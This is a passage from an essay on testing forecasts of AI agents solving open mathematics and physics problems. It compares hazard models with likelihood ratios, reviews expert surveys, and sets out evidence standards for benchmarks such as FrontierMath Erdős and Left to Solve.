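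A more general sceptical argument against any forecast of this kind is that "doing mathematics" is a broad category, and its hardest tasks may have little in common with the rest. Adjusting the layout of a web page and inventing a new algorithm are both programming, but a person or machine that can do the first may be nowhere near able to do the second. Similarly, proving a new theorem may be very different from thinking up a concept that other mathematicians adopt and build theories on. Most successes in a category come from its easier tasks, so they are weak evidence about the hardest.

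Some numbers show how this works. Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance that agents of the present kind can create important new theories. Agents that can do so would, let us say, certainly have solved 32 of the top 100 problems by now. If agents without that ability had an 80% chance of solving as many, the count should raise the sceptic's estimate only to

$$\frac{0.2\times1}{0.2\times1+0.8\times0.8}\approx24\%.$$

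But if agents without the ability had only a 10% chance of doing so well, the estimate should rise to 71%. So the disagreement is mostly about how likely the successes would be if agents lacked the deeper ability. Predictions made before the successes are a better guide to this than judgments made afterwards, when it is easy to call them unsurprising. Many experts had placed the limits of AI well below what it has since done.

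Naskręcki used to be among them. When the best models could solve only a handful of the research-level problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, he told Science in Poland that AI was brilliant at combining existing knowledge but could not create new concepts, and that "no current model" would work out how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In March 2026 a model solved a problem he had curated for about 20 years, and he wrote that "my singularity has just happened", as NDTV reported. Five months later he predicted a million theorems.

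Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that AI was at about contest level and that "mildly interesting" conjectures might be resolved within a year. He meant conjectures that somebody had stated in print and, with luck, had spent a few hours on. The Algorithmic Bridge dates his remark about contests to January 2026 and considers it obsolete by May, the month of the unit distance result. In October, after OpenAI's model excluded zeros of the zeta function from a wide strip, Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". djbinder recalls an earlier time when people mocked language models because they could not reliably multiply numbers.

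This record is impressive, but it has its own selection effect. People remember the limits that AI passed, because each one made news, and tend to forget the optimistic forecasts that failed, such as Naskręcki's million. His earlier statement about the Riemann hypothesis was correct as worded, since it concerned the models of the time.

The limits that agents have overcome are also similar, in that almost all concerned precisely stated questions that a proof can settle. The sceptical argument is now much weaker for such questions, because agents played a large part in settling the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes, which were about as hard as any of them. The argument is still strong for new concepts and theories. The best evidence against it there would be mathematicians widely using ideas from agents' proofs in their own work. The bizarre code in the Unique Games proof may be such an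 idea, but it is too early to tell. There is even less evidence from physics, where agents have yet to lead the development of a new theory.

### What the surveys asked

Forecasts can also come from surveys of experts, which might seem a better source than extrapolation from a few months of results. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In October Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compares the company's staff with the American public. Mowshowitz also quotes a forecast that Benjamin Todd made in November by extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads.

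| Who, and when they answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff and US adults, August 2026 | Will AI be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% of responding staff and 39% of adults expect so |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April and May 2026 | When will AI outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century? | Median expert 2050, median superforecaster 2047 |
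| Benjamin Todd, November 2026 | When will Claude lead research inside Anthropic? | By mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of the year |

The Anthropic survey asked about a single discovery, and one discovery takes much less than general success. If an agent had only a 0.3% chance of success on each of 1,000 important problems, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be

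$$1-0.997^{1000}\approx95\%,$$

although it would solve only about three of the 1,000. Somebody who agrees with the 91% could therefore still expect almost every important problem to stay open. The question also leaves out mathematics, strictly speaking, since there is no Nobel Prize for it, and respondents could differ over what counts as Nobel-level.

Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, so their disagreement about 2030 is mostly about how to extrapolate from the same successes. Staff may have better information because they see models before the public does, but they also work for a company that benefits from high expectations. Both groups answered before the Navier–Stokes result.

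The Forecasting Research Institute's question is at the opposite extreme because it covers every occupation. AI could settle every problem on djbinder's list and still fall short of good lawyers, managers or editors, so a date around 2050 is compatible with 93 solved problems by late 2027. The medians also leave out the possibility that AI never reaches the milestone this century, and including it would push the dates later. The panel answered before most of the year's big results, so some members might now give earlier dates. Mowshowitz reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic was enough by itself to lead many people to shorten their forecasts.

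Todd's forecast covers only one company's research, much of which is experiments with measurable results. It bears on how fast the models will improve, and therefore on the hazard, but nobody has measured the link between better models and harder problems. None of the three forecasts specifies a list of open problems or what would count as solving them, so someone who made any one of these forecasts could still expect 40, 69 or 93 of djbinder's hundred.

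## What evidence would decide between the forecasts

The three hazard models give the same figure for the first count of solved problems but different figures for the next. When djbinder published the ranking on 2 December 2026, 68 of the 100 most-discussed problems were still open. For the six months to June 2027, the model with a constant hazard predicts about 22 more solutions, the model with a limit of 40 reachable problems predicts about 6, and the model whose hazard doubles every six months predicts about 37.

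### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. It tells people how far to change their minds:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\text{likelihood ratio}.$$

Someone might initially think the doubling hazard is ten times as likely as the constant one. If they then observe something that is 100 times as likely under the constant hazard as under the doubling one, they should consider the constant hazard ten times as likely.

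Suppose 20 of the 68 problems are solved by June. If every problem has the same chance p, independently of the rest, the probability that exactly k of n are solved is

$$\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The first factor is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels. The constant hazard gives p = 0.32 and the doubling hazard gives p = 1 − 0.68² = 0.5376, so the ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.32}{0.5376}\right)^{20}\left(\frac{0.68}{0.4624}\right)^{48}\approx 3{,}400.$$

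A strict limit of 40 allows only eight more solutions, so 20 would refute it. A looser version spreads its 6.4 expected solutions evenly over all 68 problems, so p is about 0.094. With that value, the same formula favours the constant hazard by about 45,000 to 1.

Both ratios overstate how much we would learn. We get 3,400 by assuming that the chance of a solution in the first six months was exactly 32%, but a chance of 23% and some luck could also have produced 32 solutions. If we instead fit each model's starting rate to both counts, that chance is 31% under the constant hazard and 23% under the doubling hazard, and the ratio falls to about 50.

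Someone who believes in a limit can also raise it after seeing the count. If 60 problems were within reach, 28 would still be open, and about 15 of those should be solved by June. Solving 20 would be only slightly surprising, and would favour the constant hazard by just 4 to 1. The large ratios therefore apply only to people who commit to their numbers before the count.

### When one release solves many problems

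The formula also treats the 68 problems as independent, but a single new model can solve many at once. If the problems instead came in blocks of four, each solved completely or not at all, five of the 17 blocks would be solved. Both exponents in the formula would be a quarter of what they were, so the new ratio would be the fourth root of the old one.

| Problems solved together | Independent blocks | Constant against doubling | Constant against the loose limit of 40 |
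|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 3,400 to 1 | 45,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 34 | 58 to 1 | 210 to 1 |
| 4 | 17 | 8 to 1 | 15 to 1 |

If each model can also have its own starting rate, treating the solutions as blocks of four reduces the ratio from 50 to less than 3. If all 20 solutions succeeded or failed together, even the ratio of 45,000 would shrink to about 1.7. Real problems are less tightly linked than this, so taking the roots understates the strength of the evidence for blocks of a given size.

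Solutions arrive in bursts. FrontierMath Erdős, the list that Thomas Bloom chose in August, also has 68 entries. By 29 October, 17 had been solved, and Epoch AI reports that many of these solutions came at once in OpenAI's October release.

Problems can also be linked by subject. Bloom picked his so that solving one would not immediately solve another, but seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 5, 7}. One new insight about these sets could conceivably lead to solutions to all seven, though Bloom would find that surprising.

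The forecasts will be much easier to tell apart by December 2027, when the constant hazard predicts that 37 of the 68 problems will have been solved and the doubling hazard predicts 61. If 37 are solved, the evidence will favour the constant hazard by about 1,300 to 1, even with blocks of four.

### A standard of evidence

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) writes the claim about AI's abilities as a template: some tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and some level of quality. A forecast is testable only when its holder has specified what each "some" means. Otherwise, people who interpret the terms differently can argue at length without disagreeing about any fact.

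The weaknesses in the evidence so far suggest six requirements:

1. **A dated, fixed list that outsiders have ranked.** OpenAI chose its 4,000 problems without explaining how, so its success rate can't be applied to any other set.
2. **Every attempt and its cost.** The successes alone give neither a success rate nor a price per solution.
3. **A log of human help.** It should cover every stage from choosing the problem to writing up the answer, including hints that staff pass between agents, which mattered in the Navier–Stokes run.
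4. **A check of the proof and of the statement match.** Lean can do most of the first, but people have to do the second.
5. **A deadline.** Without one, a forecast that fails can always be described as early.
6. **Thresholds set beforehand.** These should say how many solutions would count for or against each forecast, and what counts as a solution.

Rules about what counts have already changed scores. Epoch AI allowed $300 per attempt on Bloom's list. OpenAI had not published the prices of GPT-6 Astra, so the software metered its spending at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. With the extra spending this allowed, Astra disproved Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem asks how small the largest number in a set can be if no two of its subsets have the same sum. Powers of two such as 1, 2, 4, 8 work,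 but 3, 5, 6, 7 also works and has a smaller largest number. Astra proved that the largest number can be reduced, relative to powers of two, by as large a factor as one likes. At the real prices the attempt had cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it, and Astra's official score is two out of 68 rather than three.

Forecasts also need a rule for counting partial answers. Bloom's list turns the plane-colouring problem into three conjectures, one for each possible answer. OpenAI's model ruled out 5 in October, which settled one entry completely, although mathematicians still don't know the answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus has been counted as solving nine Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine formal statements came from seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of those.

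The threshold should also be below 100%, because some problems may be impossible to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes problems such as finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. No agent can produce such a matrix if none exists. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems in the collection may have no solution of the required kind.

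### How existing efforts compare

| Effort | List | Attempts and costs | Human help | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 open conjectures, chosen by Bloom | All scored attempts, with costs | None allowed | Lean; Bloom reviewed the newly written statements |
| OEIS Open | 492 little-studied conjectures, chosen by Google DeepMind | All, with costs | None allowed | Lean, with a few faulty statements |
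| First Proof, later batches | Ten new problems each time, already solved in private | All, with costs | None allowed | Specialist referees |
| OpenFrontiers-Bench | 200 problems, 110 of them already solved | All on a subset of 50, with time limits | None allowed | Two Lean checkers; AI agents reviewed the statements |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 problems, unpublished | Average computing power for successes | Prompts for ten results | Lean for under half the manuscripts |
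| Left to Solve | Tens of thousands of problems | Failed attempts published | Agent, model and owner named | Lean, with many disputed matches |

FrontierMath Erdős comes closest to the standard. Its checker, Comparator, accepts a proof only if the theorem is identical to the trusted statement, and runs on a separate machine image that the agent can't alter. The official run with Astra cost roughly $20,000, so expense is a weak reason for companies that spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes not to run similar tests.

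The table has no column for deadlines and thresholds because none of these efforts ties its list to a forecast. First Proof gives agents 24 hours and Epoch AI gives them 72, but those limits apply to a single attempt. Someone still has to predict how many of Bloom's 51 remaining conjectures will be solved by a given date, and say what a lower number would mean.

### Left to Solve

Left to Solve is the largest public attempt to solve open problems with AI agents, but it meets only some of these requirements. An 18-year-old engineering student in France runs the website, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. A visitor copies one line of instructions into an agent such as Claude Code or Codex. The agent picks a problem, works on it on the visitor's computer and sends back a proof. The site accepts the proof only if it passes Lean's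 check.

Left to Solve, a site that lists open problems and gives each an estimated difficulty from 1 to 100, had 57,410 problems in late November. Only 1,939 of them had a statement in Lean for an agent to prove. On one day that week, 119 people's agents took on 1,109 problems and sent 520 proofs, of which 357 passed Lean's check. The site's own count of open problems solved was still zero, and nearly all its Lean proofs were of results that mathematicians already knew.

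The most useful part of the site is a page called the Graveyard, which records every attempt that an agent handed back and the reason. Most companies keep this information to themselves. It supplies part of the missing count of attempts needed to calculate a success rate, and it can keep later agents from repeating failed approaches. The site also names the agent and model behind each result, but it doesn't show how much a person steered the agent on a private computer.

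A few days later Tom's Guide reported more than 2,600 solved problems. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), by Richard DeMillo, objects that thousands of the accepted proofs still need a human to judge them and that many answer the wrong question. DeMillo is a severe critic of machine-checked proofs in general and has even called the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis invalid. But simple arithmetic supports his objection to the accepted proofs.

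Suppose 5% of the 1,939 formal statements contain a mistake that makes them easy to prove, and agents can prove all of these but only 1% of the correct ones. Agents would then prove about 97 faulty statements and 18 correct ones, so 84% of the apparent solutions would not solve the intended problem, even though Lean had checked every proof correctly.

Yao and colleagues plan for this on OpenFrontiers-Bench. If Lean accepts a proof of an open problem, they assume that the formal statement is probably faulty and review it before claiming anything. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026), a discussion among number-sequence enthusiasts, one member also advises suspicion whenever an agent settles an interesting conjecture for about a dollar. Another member found a case in which the model's own output identified the formal statement as wrong.

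The list also changes. By 2 December the home page listed 45,232 open problems, 12,178 fewer than in late November. The claimed solutions explain only about a fifth of that fall, so most of it must have come from changes to the list. A forecaster who used the site's total to measure progress would have been badly misled within a week.

### Results that should change minds about mathematics

One reasonable rule is that people should give up a position when the evidence favours a rival by at least 20 to 1, after the correction for blocks of four. Applied to djbinder's 68 problems, the rule gives these thresholds for June 2027:

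| Position | Predicted solutions | Its holders should give it up after |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard doubles every six months | 37 | 15 or fewer |
| The hazard is constant | 22 | 4 or fewer, or 43 or more |
| About 40 problems are within reach | 6 | 21 or more |

Anyone who insists that exactly 40 are within reach should give up sooner, at the ninth solution.

This test may well be inconclusive. If the hazard is constant and problems are solved in blocks of four, the count has only about a 16% chance of being low enough to rule out a doubling hazard. If the hazard is doubling, the count has about a 26% chance of being high enough to rule out a constant one. The December 2027 count should distinguish between the two much better, so it makes sense to set thresholds for both dates now.

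These counts don't measure autonomy, since a problem that people solved with heavy help from AI counts as much as one that an agent solved alone. People who think agents depend on human strategy should change their minds if, according to the logs, at least half of the newly solved problems took only a statement and a generic prompt. If the logs for most of the important solutions contain mathematical hints, those who think agents already work alone should reconsider.

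Some forecasts go beyond solving problems. In his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, the new Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) calls this prediction irresponsible, particularly because it demoralizes young mathematicians. Even if this criticism of the prediction's effects is justified, the prediction could still be correct.

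Later papers can test the part about definitions, which no list of theorems can do. If mathematicians have not taken up any definition or conjecture that an agent proposed unprompted by the end of 2029, Tsimerman's supporters should give up that part of the forecast. If several such definitions have by then become standard tools in papers by people with no link to the AI companies, the sceptics should give up the view that agents only recombine existing ideas.

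Tao explains why this evidence is slow to arrive. He describes five stages for a solution: finding it, verifying it, communicating it clearly, persuading other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. Agents and Lean have made the first two much faster. But acceptance depends on other people, so authors can't speed it up at will, even with these tools. In August the Erdős problems website already had dozens of AI-written proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for.

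Peter Sarnak has proposed a more controlled test of whether AI can develop a theory, which *From Solvers to Research* describes. His "AlphaZero Test" asks a theorem prover to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without any outside data or theory. The conjecture concerns the coefficients of

$$q\prod_{n\ge1}(1-q^n)^{24}=q-24q^2+252q^3-\dots$$

and limits the size of the coefficient of $q^p$, for any prime p, to $2p^{11/2}$. For p = 2 the coefficient is −24 and the limit is about 90. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974 using geometry that other mathematicians had spent decades developing.

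A prover that succeeded would have had to rebuild much of that geometry or find a substitute, which would be very strong evidence that it could create theories. A failure would be weak evidence about whether agents can solve open problems, because agents and mathematicians normally have access to the literature. The test is also expensive, because ordinary language models were trained on text about Deligne's proof and somebody would have to train a new one without it.

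### Results that should change minds about physics

The forecasts for physics need their own tests because solving every problem on djbinder's list would leave most of them untouched.

Some people think AI agents' progress in physics is a year behind their progress in mathematics, so physics in late 2027 should look like mathematics in late 2026. To test this, physicists could write down 100 open theoretical questions now, each with a definite answer that specialists know how to check, such as whether a proposed theory contradicts itself. If the one-year delay is right, agents should help to settle roughly a third of them in the second half of 2027. If agents settle fewer than five, supporters of this view should give it up. Others think agents will remain excellent at calculation but poor at research. They should give up that view if agents settle 30 or more of the questions, or if physicists,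 rather than models, judge that agents have completed 80% of new whole-project tasks like those in FrontierPhysics.

These tests concern only what theories imply. For a new theory of nature, the decisive result would be a new prediction that an experiment confirms. To count as strong evidence, the prediction has to differ from that of the accepted theory, and the agent has to publish it before the measurement. It also has to be clear from the log that the agent, not a physicist, supplied the main idea. Two independent groups should then confirm the prediction.

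Likelihood ratios work for measurements as well. Einstein's theory predicts that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, and the Newtonian estimate is 0.87. Suppose astronomers measure 1.6 with a standard error of 0.3. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the ratio in favour of Einstein is

$$\exp\left(\frac{(1.6-0.87)^2-(1.6-1.75)^2}{2\times0.3^2}\right)\approx17.$$

With a standard error of 0.1, the same reading would favour Einstein by more than 100 billion to 1. A more precise instrument can therefore be far more useful than a cleverer argument. With a ratio that large, the biggest remaining risk would be a fault in the instrument, so a second group should repeat the measurement.

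Selection effects apply to predictions too. An agent can write a thousand predictions in an afternoon. If each has a 1% chance of coming true for unrelated reasons, about ten will, and a company could announce only those ten. So the agent has to publish its full list of predictions in advance, just as it would publish a list of problems.

Such a result should convince Adam Frank and Hontas Farmer that an agent can advance physical theory. It would not refute Farmer's argument that a theory needs evidence, because the agent would have met that requirement. People who expect AI to "just keep plowing through every discipline", in Kevin Roose's phrase, should give up that forecast for physics if agents keep solving major mathematical problems through 2029 without producing one confirmed prediction of this kind.

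Building a new accelerator takes longer than three years, so this deadline would be unfair in quantum gravity. It is reasonable for high-temperature superconductors because laboratories could make and test new compounds within months. An agent with a better theory of these materials could predict the temperatures at which ten new compounds lose their electrical resistance, and the laboratories could check those predictions.

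### Objections to the standard

**Laboratories keep their best models private.** This would be a serious problem for a test that covered only models outsiders can use. Epoch AI tested five such models on Bloom's list of problems, including a pre-release version of Astra, and only Astra solved any. A few weeks later, OpenAI's unreleased model solved many of the same problems. A forecast about open problems avoids most of this difficulty because it counts any published solution, whoever found it, but an unpublished proof can't settle the question for anyone outside the company.

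A company could still hold back results until after a deadline. One remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, on the day the agent finishes a proof. The code doesn't reveal the proof, but when the company releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the file existed on that date. The company would also have to publish a hash of its list of attempted problems, because otherwise the hashes would cover only its successes.

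**Solutions can leak into training data.** A problem that is still open has no solution to leak, though models can train on its partial results, just as human mathematicians can read them. Once somebody solves the problem, later models may train on the solution. Epoch AI therefore drops any problem solved before a model's training data ended and compares all models on the rest. As of 29 October, this rule had removed no problems, because the latest training cutoff of any model it had tested was June 2026, before the first problem was solved.

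Excluding problems whose solutions a model might already have learned will leave fewer problems for testing newer models. When Yao and colleagues did this, 30 of their 40 solved problems remained for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 15 for GPT-6.1 Sol and only five for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek solved one of its five, which is consistent with a true success rate from 4% to 62%. Tests of rediscovery therefore need a steady supply of new problems.

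Companies can also target the problems on a published list, even without a leak. To measure this effect, the organizers could randomly split a ranking in half, publish one half, and keep the other secret until the deadline. If agents solved 40% of the published half and 20% of the secret half, the difference would mostly reflect targeting, and 20% would be the better estimate of the share of other problems they could solve.

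**Importance is disputed.** Bloom calls his selection "a very personal and subjective judgement" and expects every mathematician interested in Erdős's problems to choose differently. But he did have a criterion, which was that a human solution to any of the problems should be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI instead sorts its collection into tiers with the help of an editorial board of mathematicians, and ProofAtlas uses comparisons made by language models.

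The simplest response is to use several lists and see whether agents do about equally well on each. If agents solve a third of the open problems on every list, the argument about which list is best doesn't matter. If they solve half of one and almost none of another, the difference shows which kinds of important problem they can't yet solve. The lists need checking first. ProofAtlas keeps its ranks fixed after a problem is solved, which is useful here, but only 148 of its 500 entries have separately dated notes on the problem's status, and some of the others may already have solutions.

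Suvrat Raju told Kagan-Kans that asking about open research is "not an evaluation" when explaining why TheoPhysEval would have no second version. Open questions have no answer key, and a failure on one is hard to interpret because the question may be impossible, badly posed or too hard for anyone to solve for another century. A score of 3% on Bloom's list therefore does not show that Astra is a poor mathematician.

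Testing a forecast requires less than evaluating a model. It takes a way to recognize solutions and a prediction of how many will appear by a given date. Nobody needs to know how difficult each problem is, as long as rival forecasts give different totals. In mathematics, researchers can usually check solutions with Lean, and they can compare the rate of new solutions with the rate at which humans solved problems in the decades before 2026.

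Raju's remark is harder to answer in physics. For many open questions, specialists would have to agree on what counts as a solution before an agent tried, and five eminent physicists needed about a month to judge one formal theorem about Yang–Mills theory. The list should exclude questions on which they can't agree, even though some of these are the most important in the field. A good result on the remaining questions would be weak evidence that agents could explain dark matter.
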